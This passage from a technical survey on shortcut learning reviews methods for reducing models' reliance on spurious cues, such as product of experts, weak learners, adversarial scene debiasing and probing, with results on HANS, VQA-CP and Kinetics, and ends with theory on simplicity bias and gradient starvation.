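Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to video. They attached a classifier that predicts the scene from the video features, and reversed its gradients so that the features would carry less information about the scene. Since their training videos have no scene labels, they used the predictions of a network trained to recognise places as labels. They also added a loss for copies of the videos with the people covered up. The model should not be able to identify the action in these copies, so the loss trains it to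 spread its probability evenly over all actions.

They trained a video network this way on 200 Kinetics actions, then fine-tuned it on other datasets. The scene classifier identified the scene from the network's features 29.7% of the time without this training method and 2.9% with it. Guessing would be right 0.3% of the time.

| Test | Ordinary first training | Adversarial first training |
|---|---|---|
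| HMDB51 | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| UCF101 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Diving48 | 18.0% | 20.5% |

On HMDB51, the scene loss alone gave 56.2% and the loss for covered people alone gave 55.1%, so most of the gain came from the scene loss. Choi and colleagues report that the relative improvement was larger on datasets where scenes predict the action less well, with a correlation of −0.90 across seven train-test splits. We would expect this if the network had learned to rely less on scenes. But the relative improvement on Diving48 is as large as 14% mainly because the starting score was so low, and the absolute improvement was smaller than on HMDB51. Also, six of the seven points in the correlation come from splits of just two datasets.

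Scene information can also remain in the encoder even when a scene classifier performs poorly. Belinkov and colleagues warn that a classifier and an encoder trained against each other can adapt to one another, so that the cue is hidden from that classifier but still present.

Treating the scene as the cue also leaves out other cues, such as objects and clothing. *ALBAR* uses adversarial training against everything static in a video, in the foreground and background, and needs no scene labels. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) trains a video network to produce features that differ from those of a network that processes single frames. This raised accuracy on Kinetics from 54.5% to 55.8%, and on the mimed actions of Mimetics from 18.9% to 22.4%. Two methods that modify the main model's logits, as the product of experts does, did worse. The paper suggests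 that Kinetics is so difficult that modifying the logits prevents proper training.

Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, combine both ideas. Their model has two streams. In one version, the main stream receives the normal video, and the static stream receives either the same frames in random order or one frame repeated. A loss based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence, pushes the main stream's features to be independent of the static stream's. Each stream also has a scene classifier, with gradients reversed only for the main stream. At test time, the model uses only the main stream.

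They tested this on UCF101 and on Temporal-32, a set of 32 Kinetics actions that people find hard to recognise when the frames are shuffled. The table's third column shows accuracy on videos with the people removed, as a share of accuracy on the original videos. The fourth shows how often the model named the person's action when the background came from a video of another action.

| Model | Accuracy | Share kept without people | Person's action on a swapped background |
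|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-32: main stream trained alone | 80.9% | 77.0% | 9.6% |
| Temporal-32: two streams | 74.5% | 70.4% | 16.1% |
| Temporal-32: two streams and scene loss | 73.9% | 66.5% | 14.6% |
| UCF101: main stream trained alone | 91.8% | 69.2% | 19.6% |
| UCF101: two streams | 91.3% | 60.8% | 25.7% |
| UCF101: two streams and scene loss | 91.6% | 60.9% | 25.5% |

The models relied less on the background on both datasets, but they still kept most of their accuracy without the people. The scene loss helped on one measure for Temporal-32 and made almost no difference on UCF101. Kobayashi and colleagues say that its effect depends heavily on the dataset and the settings. The seven-point drop in accuracy on Temporal-32 is surprising because its actions were chosen to require motion. The ordinary model evidently recognized them largely by using the background.

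Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the test videos have the usual backgrounds. When Zhou and colleagues gave a model only the people, with their surroundings removed, it relied less on backgrounds, but its accuracy on 50 Kinetics actions dropped sharply. Training on people pasted in front of unrelated places also lowered Kinetics accuracy. A basketball court is useful evidence of basketball, and whether a model should ignore it depends on where people will use the model.

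### Do the gains come from using the image?

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined HINT and SCR, two other methods that had done well on VQA-CP v2. Both use people's judgements of which parts of an image matter for a question, and train the model to be more sensitive to those parts. To test whether this explained their success, Shrestha and colleagues trained models with the same methods but used inverted judgements, which pointed to irrelevant regions, or random ones.

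| Method | VQA-CP v2, training | VQA-CP v2, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown, ordinary training | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random regions | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
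| Pushing all answers towards zero | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

The regions made no measurable difference to the test score. All the variants lowered accuracy on the training set, and Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work as regularisation, stopping the model from fitting the training answers so closely, which helps when the test reverses those answers. To confirm this, they added a loss that pushes the scores of all possible answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this loss, which uses no information about the images, to only 1% of the training examples gave a score of 48.9%.

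They did not test the product of experts, so their result doesn't show that it works the same way. But the learned-mixin without the penalty scored 48.69%, about the same as this crude loss on the same test with the same kind of main model. Only the version tuned on the test set did clearly better. A score in this range on VQA-CP is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use the image.

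Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend methods like HINT and SCR. These methods rely on the relevant object being present in the features the model receives, but the image-processing networks that produce those features often miss or misidentify it. When Reich and Schultz corrected this in training and testing, the methods became much more effective. Their result suggests that directing a model to the right part of an image can help, but it does not explain why random regions worked just as well on the standard test. Shrestha and colleagues also thought the approach was worth pursuing and asked for better tests of whether a model uses the right region. For about 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three most relevant.

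### The cue remains in the model's features

Mendelson and Belinkov asked whether models that rely less on a cue also contain less information about it. They froze BERT models trained on inference data and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on their features to detect a cue, such as whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They measured how easily the probe could detect the cue by "compression", the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without the features divided by the number needed with them. Compression is 1 when the features do not help and high when the probe learns the cue from few examples.

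| BERT, for MNLI | Compression, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |

The HANS columns give accuracy on the non-entailed pairs. Both methods used a bias-only model with overlap features, trained at the same time as the main model. Fine-tuning made the cues easier to extract, and methods meant to reduce reliance on the cues made extraction even easier. Strengthening debiased focal loss by raising its power from 1 to 4 increased the effect. Across methods, the correlation between improvement on a challenge set and compression was positive in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset and negative (−0.26) in the seventh, negation in MNLI. Each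 correlation is based on only six to eight models.

The finding is less surprising given that a model must detect a cue to correct for it. In the experiment with two planted tokens, the main model could cancel the bias-only model's prediction only because it kept track of the first token. Mendelson and Belinkov write that greater extractability is "not necessarily a bad trait", since information about negation words may also be useful for the task. A probe also shows that the information is available, but not whether the model's answers depend on it.

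However, a method can improve robustness without making the cue easier to extract. On SNLI, two of the methods did better on HANS without making overlap easier to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the probing on three datasets and confirmed that the earlier methods make several cues easier to extract, but its own method, DCT, made them harder to extract. Korakakis and colleagues also report that their models' features contain less information about shortcuts. Their models did better out of distribution than those trained with the product of experts.

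*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) takes the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights of an instruction-tuned language model, splits it into components ordered by size, and keeps only the largest. On four datasets with naturally occurring shortcuts, the model's response to the shortcut was mainly in the smaller components, so removing them after training could reduce that response without a bias-only model. The method failed when a planted marker in film reviews predicted every label. In that case, fine-tuning had taught the model only the shortcut, and removing components only moved the model back towards its original state.

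### What the model learns instead

A model that stops using one cue may start using another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, using six tasks with two planted cues each. They gave the bias-only model one cue and hid the other. In the pronoun task, which uses examples from DPR, both sentences normally begin "In the story". The cue given to the bias-only model is a change from "In" to "Within" or "Inside". The hidden cue is whether both sentences have the same longer opening, such as "In the story being told".

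The product of experts worked as intended on the named cue. After ordinary training, BERT's answers agreed with that cue 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. After training with the product of experts, they agreed about half the time, the rate expected by chance with two labels. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the hidden cue, and accuracy on examples with neither cue.

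| Task | Hidden cue, ordinary | Hidden cue, product | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is greater | 53% | 60% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Which of two sums is greater | 61% | 63% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 69% | 99% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75% | 100% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Sentences with "and" and "or" | 64% | 75% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
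| What a pronoun refers to | 73% | 100% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

The models relied more on the hidden cue on every task, and almost entirely on it for the two tasks that BERT could not learn at all. Testing them only on the named cue would have made the training look successful. Accuracy on the examples without cues hardly improved on any task. Another method, which makes the model less confident on examples with the named cue, caused less switching to the hidden cue, but on the two hardest tasks the model learned neither the hidden cue nor the task.

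Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden cue, so a model could only use the named cue or learn the task itself. With the product, accuracy on finding the greater number rose from 86.7% to 95.2%, but accuracy on comparing sums fell from 85.3% to 69.8%. The divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed at chance. Taking away a cue can therefore help a model that is able to learn the task, but it does not give a model an ability it lacks. DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, showed the same overall pattern.

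In further tests on synonyms and antonyms, the product worked better with more training data. When more of the labels were wrong, the product made the model rely more on the hidden cue. Discarding all examples with the named cue worked worst when the cue was common, because too few examples remained.

These experiments use at most two planted cues, which Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge is simpler than any real dataset. With many weak cues, a model might switch less completely. But the results of Si and colleagues on real questions are consistent with switching, since LMH's gain on VQA-CP v2 mostly did not carry over to tests of other cues.

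## Small models that find the cues without being told

A bias-only model counters only the cues that researchers have named, and Ravichander and colleagues showed that a main model trained against one cue may switch to another. A more general method would find the cues automatically. Most attempts start from the hypothesis that shortcuts are simpler than the task, so a model too small for the task should learn mainly shortcuts. Researchers can train such a model, called a weak learner, on the ordinary data and use it in place of the bias-only model.

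This works only if the weak learner picks up the cues without any information about them and learns little else, because training does less to teach the main model whatever the weak learner has already learned.

### A model with four million parameters

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, tested the idea on MNLI. Their weak learner was TinyBERT, a pretrained language model with 4 million parameters, and their main model was BERT, with 110 million. They trained TinyBERT on the whole MNLI training set in the ordinary way, froze it, and then trained BERT alongside it with the product of experts.

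TinyBERT scored 67% on MNLI, compared with 84.5% for BERT. On HANS, where every pair has high word overlap, it was right on 99.8% of the entailed pairs and 0.44% of the others, so it answered "entailment" almost every time.

Sanh and colleagues then sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. In 46% of them it had wrongly predicted contradiction, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. In 51% it had wrongly predicted entailment, mostly where the premise and hypothesis shared five or more words. For example, it predicted that "Conservatives concede that some safety net may be necessary" entailed the same sentence about Democrats. Negative words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to go with predictions of contradiction, a possible cue that the researchers had not been looking for. However, cues are most likely to show in confident errors,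 so this sample is little help in explaining how TinyBERT classified the 67% of examples it got right.

The two-label case shows how the main model learns from these errors. Let m be the main model's logit for the correct label and w the weak learner's, with positive values favouring that label. The loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−(m + w))), and its gradient with respect to m has size 1 / (1 + exp(m + w)). The table gives this size for some illustrative values.

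| Weak learner | w | Main model undecided (m = 0) | Main model confident and right (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | −5 | 0.993 | 0.500 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| Confident and right | 5 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

As with a bias-only model, the main model learns little from examples that the weak learner gets right with confidence. It keeps learning from examples that the weak learner gets wrong with confidence, even after its own answer is right, because it has to outweigh the weak learner's mistake. MNLI has many examples of both kinds, and many where the weak learner is unsure.

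Sanh and colleagues also tried a mixed loss, which adds the main model's ordinary cross-entropy loss, weighted by 0.3, to the loss of the product. The results are averages over six runs. "MNLI hard" contains the test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary | 66.93% | 99.80% | 0.44% | 46.65% |
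| BERT, ordinary | 84.52% | 98.12% | 26.74% | 76.96% |
| BERT, product | 81.35% | 81.13% | 56.41% | 76.54% |
| BERT, mixed loss | 83.32% | 94.51% | 41.35% | 77.63% |

With the product of experts, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose by nearly 30 points, but accuracy on the entailed pairs fell by 17, so some of the gain must come from answering "entailment" less often. The two halves of HANS are the same size, so overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Clark and colleagues had reached about the same accuracy, 67.9%, in 2019 with a bias-only model built from measures of word overlap, which TinyBERT did not need.

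The improvement was uneven. On the non-entailed subsequence pairs, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", accuracy rose from 10.0% to 35.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On MNLI hard, the product of experts made almost no difference, although TinyBERT had clearly learned to use negation, one of the main cues in the hypothesis.

The mixed loss recovered most of the lost accuracy on MNLI and on the entailed pairs, but kept only half of the gain on the non-entailed ones. When Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI, accuracy on the hard SNLI examples fell from 81.17% to 78.10% with the product but rose to 81.99% with the mixed loss. The mixed loss also beat the product in reading comprehension with misleading sentences, and they suggest that the weak learner had picked up useful information there.

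### When the weak learner is too strong

Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger weak learners. With the largest, which had 41 million parameters, BERT reached 97% on the non-entailed HANS pairs but only 3% on the entailed ones. Its MNLI accuracy was 28%, worse than guessing. The 97% is not evidence of robustness, because a model that never answers "entailment" would get 100% on the non-entailed pairs and 0% on the entailed ones.

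The collapse happens because a stronger weak learner is confident and right on more of the training examples, and those examples give the main model almost no gradient. The main model then learns mostly from the few examples that the weak learner gets wrong, which are a poor sample of the task.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, had the same problem. They first tried to reuse their 2019 method by training a smaller model alone, freezing it, and training the main model alongside it. The results were always poor, and sometimes close to chance. They think their small models had learned far more than the cues.

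Clark and colleagues chose small models that did well on their own, with up to half as many parameters as the main models. Their visual question answering model scored 67% on VQA v2 by itself, compared with 73.4% for the full model. Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT, which has about 4% of BERT's parameters and scored 17 points lower on MNLI. Freezing probably worked for them because of this much larger gap, and it stopped working for them too when the weak learner reached about 38% of BERT's size.

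How well a weak learner works depends on more than its number of parameters. Clark and colleagues also tried using BERT's third or sixth layer as the weak learner for natural language inference, without success. They suspect that pretraining makes even the lower layers too capable.

### Training both models at once

Clark and colleagues' solution, the mixed capacity ensemble, trains the two models together so that they can divide the work. The combined prediction is

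p̂ = softmax( log f_main(x) + log f_weak(x) + log p(y) )

where f_main and f_weak are the two models' outputs and p(y) is how common each label is. The training loss is the cross-entropy of this combined prediction plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy of the weak learner's own prediction. The extra term rewards the weak learner for any pattern it can represent, which leaves the more complex patterns to the main model.

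This loss does not stop the main model from also learning the simple patterns. Clark and colleagues therefore force the two models to be independent given the label. Each model produces a small set of features for an example. At each training step, they fit one small classifier to predict the label from the main model's features and another to predict it from the weak learner's, then multiply the predictions. By the same derivation as for the product of experts, this product is correct only if the two sets of features are independent given the label.

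Suppose there are two equally common labels, and contradiction is 80% likely when the word "not" appears. If only the weak learner's features encode the word, the product gives contradiction a probability of 80%. If both sets of features encode it, each classifier gives contradiction odds of four to one, and their product gives odds of sixteen to one, or 94%. But contradiction is still right only 80% of the time, so the average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Training can lower the loss again by removing the word from one set of features, and the extra loss on the weak learner makes it better to remove it from the main model's set. The fitting step made training take between 1.3 and 2 times as long.

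Some simple rules are legitimate, however. The words "How many" alone show that the answer should be a number, and if only the weak learner learns this rule, the main model may answer with a colour. For visual question answering, Clark and colleagues therefore keep the weak learner at test time, but only for what they call answer candidate pruning. The weak learner discards answers to which it gives a very low probability, and the main model chooses among the rest. The researchers set the threshold so that pruning would discard the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time on in-distribution data.

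They tested the method with three main models: LXMERT on VQA-CP v2, where the usual answers change between training and test; BERT on MNLI hard and HANS; and ResNet-18, an image classifier, on photographs of six kinds of animal from ImageNet. To build the animal challenge set, they trained a classifier to guess the class from small patches of an image, then selected images for which fewer than 5% of the patches gave the right answer, such as a fish photographed on dry land.

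| Test | Ordinary training | Mixed capacity ensemble | Without forced independence | Bias-only model given a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2, test | 57.65% | 68.44% | 59.10% | 70.32% |
| VQA-CP v2, in distribution | 76.95% | 74.03% | 67.56% | 70.78% |
| MNLI hard | 75.62% | 77.58% | 77.24% | 79.78% |
| HANS | 61.04% | 64.43% | 64.25% | 62.23% |
| MNLI, in distribution | 84.28% | 83.28% | 83.38% | 76.90% |
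| Animals, misleading background | 78.42% | 80.01% | 80.97% | 87.71% |
| Animals, in distribution | 90.70% | 90.05% | 89.83% | 78.38% |

The bias-only model for inference knew only about cues in the hypothesis, which explains its low score on HANS.

The gain on VQA-CP is more convincing than most because in-distribution accuracy fell by only three points. Clark and colleagues measured that accuracy on held-out examples from the same training set, as Teney and colleagues recommend. A method that merely avoided the common training answers would have lost far more. Independence was essential to the gain. Without pruning, the full method still reached 66.10%, but removing independence as well lowered the main model's score to 37.32%, far below ordinary training.

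The gains on inference and images were only 2 to 3.5 points, and forcing independence made little difference or slightly hurt the results. Clark and colleagues explain that the image model got nearly every training example right, which makes the fitting step break down. The animal test is also imperfect. Its patches include parts of the animal, so an image may be in the challenge set because the animal is hard to recognise. The weight of 0.2 was tuned on data like the challenge sets, although the same value was used for every task.

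### Limiting the data instead of the size

A large model that has seen very little data may also learn mainly cues. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tested this by adding a digit to 30% of the MNLI hypotheses. In most of these, the digit indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples where the digit was right and almost 0% where it was wrong.

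For their weak learner, they trained a second copy of BERT on just 2,000 MNLI examples for three passes. They needed repeated passes because a model trained for one pass on 5,000 examples gave most of its answers a probability of only about 0.4, too low to have much effect in a product of experts. The weak learner then made predictions for the rest of the training set, and they trained the main model against these predictions.

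The product raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, compared with 67.9% for a bias-only model that knew about word overlap. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the weak learner picking up several cues, which reduces the influence of more examples. To limit the loss, they gradually weakened its predictions during training by raising its probabilities to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8, then rescaling them. This recovered 1.2 points on MNLI and left HANS accuracy at 66.8%. On a paraphrase task, letting the power fall to 0 brought back the original errors, so BERT could still pick up the cue at the end of training.

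Targeting more than one cue may also have an advantage. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with a method that makes the main model less confident on examples that are easy for the weak learner, then tested them on four other inference datasets. Training against word overlap alone lowered accuracy on two of the four by about half a point. Using the weak learner raised accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average. The differences are small, but they fit Ravichander and colleagues' finding.

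Later methods combine these restrictions. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues build the weak learner on the main model's early layers and train both at once. *DBR* (2025) uses a simple model, a small training set and only a few words of each text, and reports better results on HANS without doing worse on the original data.

### Cues that a network learns first

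In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) studied when a cue does harm. They used coloured digits, with 99% of the training images of each digit in its usual colour. Digit and colour predict each other equally well in these images, so either can be the label. A network trained to identify the digit scored 50.34% on test images in which every digit appeared equally often in every colour, compared with 96.41% after training on images without the link between digit and colour. A network trained to identify the colour scored 99.97% with the link and 100% without it, so the digit did almost no harm as a cue.

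Failures on real datasets rarely isolate the effect of difficulty in this way. Here the two features were equally predictive and differed only in difficulty. Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry between the objects in small photographs and distortions added to them, such as fog or blur. A network trained to name the object relied on the distortion, but one trained to name the distortion was hardly affected by the object.

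The order of learning was consistent with this result. When the cue was the easier feature, the loss on typical images soon fell close to zero, while the loss on the exceptions first rose and only later began to fall. When the cue was the harder feature, the two losses were almost the same throughout training.

Nam and colleagues turned this into a training method with two networks of the same design. The weak learner uses the generalised cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is its probability for the correct label and q is 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. An example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the weak learner concentrates on what it already finds easy. The main model trains at the same time, with each example weighted by

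W = loss_weak / (loss_weak + loss_main)

If the main model's loss on an example is 0.5, a weak learner's loss of 0.1 gives the example a weight of 0.17, and a loss of 2.3 gives it a weight of 0.82.

On the coloured digits, this raised accuracy from 50.34% to 74.01%. *REPAIR*, which had information about the colours, reached 67.28%. But when Nam and colleagues trained the weak learner with standard cross-entropy, the main model scored only 49.90%, no better than with ordinary training. An ordinary network gets about half of the exceptions right, so it learns part of the intended task along with the cue. The altered loss was needed to keep the weak learner relying only on the cue.

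For a more realistic test, Nam and colleagues built the Biased Action Recognition set (BAR), which has 2,595 photographs of six actions. The training photographs show each action in a typical setting: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing by the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field, and pole vaulting against the sky. The 654 test photographs show the same actions in other settings. The method raised average accuracy from 51.85% to 62.98%. Accuracy improved for every action, though it reached only 33.72% for throwing.

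The result is surprising because the method learns from exceptions, and the training set was meant to have none. The gain probably came from photographs in which the place was less obvious. In an experiment with a planted label, Sanh and colleagues found that their method stopped helping when almost no training examples contradicted the cue. BAR also contains only still images, so the result does not show whether the method would make a video model rely less on the setting and more on movement.

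### What the weak learners learn besides cues

Small and briefly trained models do find the known cues, and they do so reliably. Utama and colleagues trained ten weak learners on different samples of MNLI. One failed to learn anything, but the others were much more accurate where a simple cue gives the right answer than where it gives the wrong one:

| Cue | Cue gives the right answer | Cue gives the wrong answer |
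|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The scores in the right-hand column are evidence against the idea that weak models learn only cues. A model that followed only the cue would get all of those examples wrong, and random guessing would get a third of them right. TinyBERT's 46.65% on MNLI hard is also well above a third. Some of this could come from word overlap, which can give the right answer where cues in the hypothesis sentence suggest the wrong one. But overlap is unlikely to account for all of it, and the failures with stronger weak learners also suggest that weak models learn more than cues. If those learners had learned only cues, the main model would still have had the rest of the task to learn.

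Limiting a weak learner's size does not cleanly separate the cues from the task, because a larger one learns more of both. Researchers must therefore decide how much it should learn. Utama and colleagues aimed for 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training examples, which avoids using the challenge set but relies on a guess about how much of the dataset can be solved from the cues. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that some cues may be complex, and a weak learner would miss those.

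Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that language models relied on MNLI's cues regardless of size. Limited capacity can force a model to use simple rules, but removing that limit does not stop the model from using them.

### Asking a language model for the cues

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for cues without relying on a weak learner. They showed GPT-4o batches of MNLI examples without labels and asked for surface patterns unrelated to the task. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. After removing duplicates and faulty code, they kept the patterns that correlated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. This reduced 625 candidates to ten, including word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis much longer than its premise.

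A pattern can predict the label without a model relying on it, so the researchers tested each pattern on trained models. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. If a model relied on the pattern, removing it should lower the probability the model gives to the associated label. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 15 points, and removing negations lowered its probability of contradiction by about 8.

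Neither model seemed to rely on the pattern most strongly linked to a label, which was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. But Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 usable examples for that test, too few to rule out a real effect. They note that each rewrite also changes other things in the sentence and often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 rewritten inference examples had clearly kept their label.

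Their counts imply that about 14% of the MNLI pairs that are not contradictions have a negation in the hypothesis. Among the pairs that TinyBERT confidently mistook for contradictions, the share was over 90%, so it was clearly following the cue.

GPT-4o's list is weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown cues, because the model's training data probably included some of the many papers about MNLI's cues, and the prompt suggested comparing the two sentences. The method also misses any cue that cannot be expressed in a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style.

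Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to build a bias-only model and trained BERT with the product of experts. The version that did best on HANS also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | HANS, all | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
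| Ordinary | 52.41 ± 1.65% | 9.53 ± 9.78% | 1.44 ± 1.23% | 5.33 ± 0.87% |
| Product | 63.84 ± 4.08% | 54.34 ± 18.90% | 15.29 ± 2.74% | 29.03 ± 1.88% |
| Product with weights | 64.99 ± 4.44% | 55.49 ± 18.54% | 19.31 ± 5.25% | 34.71 ± 0.90% |

The gain of 12.58 points is larger than the roughly six points Sanh and colleagues gained with TinyBERT, but the final score is lower because ordinary BERT started at 52.4% here, compared with 62.4% in their experiment. RoBERTa started at 74.48% and gained only about four points.

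The standard deviation on the overlap pairs is nearly 19 points, so three runs also give little evidence about which set of cues works best. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced their patterns with ten single words chosen by simple counts, the product still reached 60.49% on HANS and 40.14% on the overlap pairs. No single word can express overlap between two sentences, so much of the improvement on HANS must come from something other than explaining away the overlap, as with He and colleagues' hypothesis-only model.

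## Why training favours the simplest predictive rule

Weak learners are useful only because cues tend to be easier to learn than the task. This does not explain why a larger model that could learn the task often relies on the cue too. On a real dataset, the model may rely on the cue because it is simpler than the intended feature, or because it is more reliable than anything else the model can extract. Researchers built artificial datasets to separate these explanations, controlling how well each feature predicts the label and how hard it is to learn.

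### Two features that both predict the label

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In one of the paper's datasets, each example has 50 features, any one of which determines the label. The simplest feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. Each of the other 49 features falls into one of five intervals with alternating labels, so a classifier using it needs four thresholds.

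The networks used only the simple feature. When Shah and colleagues shuffled its values among the test examples, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling the other 49 features changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence. Networks still relied on the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones. Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

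For a version with pictures, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a zero always appears above a car, and in the other a one always appears above a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and swapping the photographs at random made no difference. One of the four, GoogLeNet, can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, so the photographs were easily good enough to learn from, although in practice they were slightly less reliable than the digits.

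In a further experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94% and 95% on the test and did not use the complex features. They got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning the better one. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates and other settings, but none fixed the problem. They conjecture that the result extends to other datasets.

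### Predictive features and available features

Simplicity is only one reason a feature might be easy for a network to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data with two correlated features and made one more available by amplifying it in the input. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of both features, so they measured how far a network's reliance on the more available feature exceeded the ideal classifier's.

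When both features predicted correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ half the distance between its averages for the two classes, so that a larger μ makes the feature more predictive. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

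a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

In this set-up, a feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this rule, the network favours the less accurate feature once that feature's amplification is about 1.24 times as large as the other's. The derivation uses several approximations, so this threshold is only a rough guide. Under the same analysis, a linear network does not favour the more available feature.

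Size can also make a feature more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The classifier relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. A large circle is no simpler than a small square, so "simplest" is a slightly misleading word for the features networks rely on.

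The same pattern appeared in experiments on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive of bird type in training, accuracy on birds shown on the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the birds or removing patches or colour from the background raised that accuracy.

### How one feature starves another

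The cross-entropy loss provides a mechanism for these preferences. Suppose there are two labels, and the logit for the correct one is the sum of a contribution c from the cue and a contribution g from the intended feature. The arithmetic is then the same as in the product of experts, with c in place of the weak learner's logit. If the network learns the cue first and c reaches 5 while g is still 0, the gradient for g falls from 0.5 to 0.007.

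*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*. They proved that in a simplified, very wide network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues point out that this notion of strength combines predictivity and availability.

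In a small demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the crescents were moved slightly apart, leaving a narrow straight gap, the network used almost only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

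The effect is weaker when some training examples contradict the cue. In the arithmetic above, c is −5 for such an example, so the gradient is 0.993. If these exceptions make up 1% of the data, they supply about 60% of the remaining gradient for the intended feature. A few counterexamples can therefore matter a great deal, unless the network memorises them.

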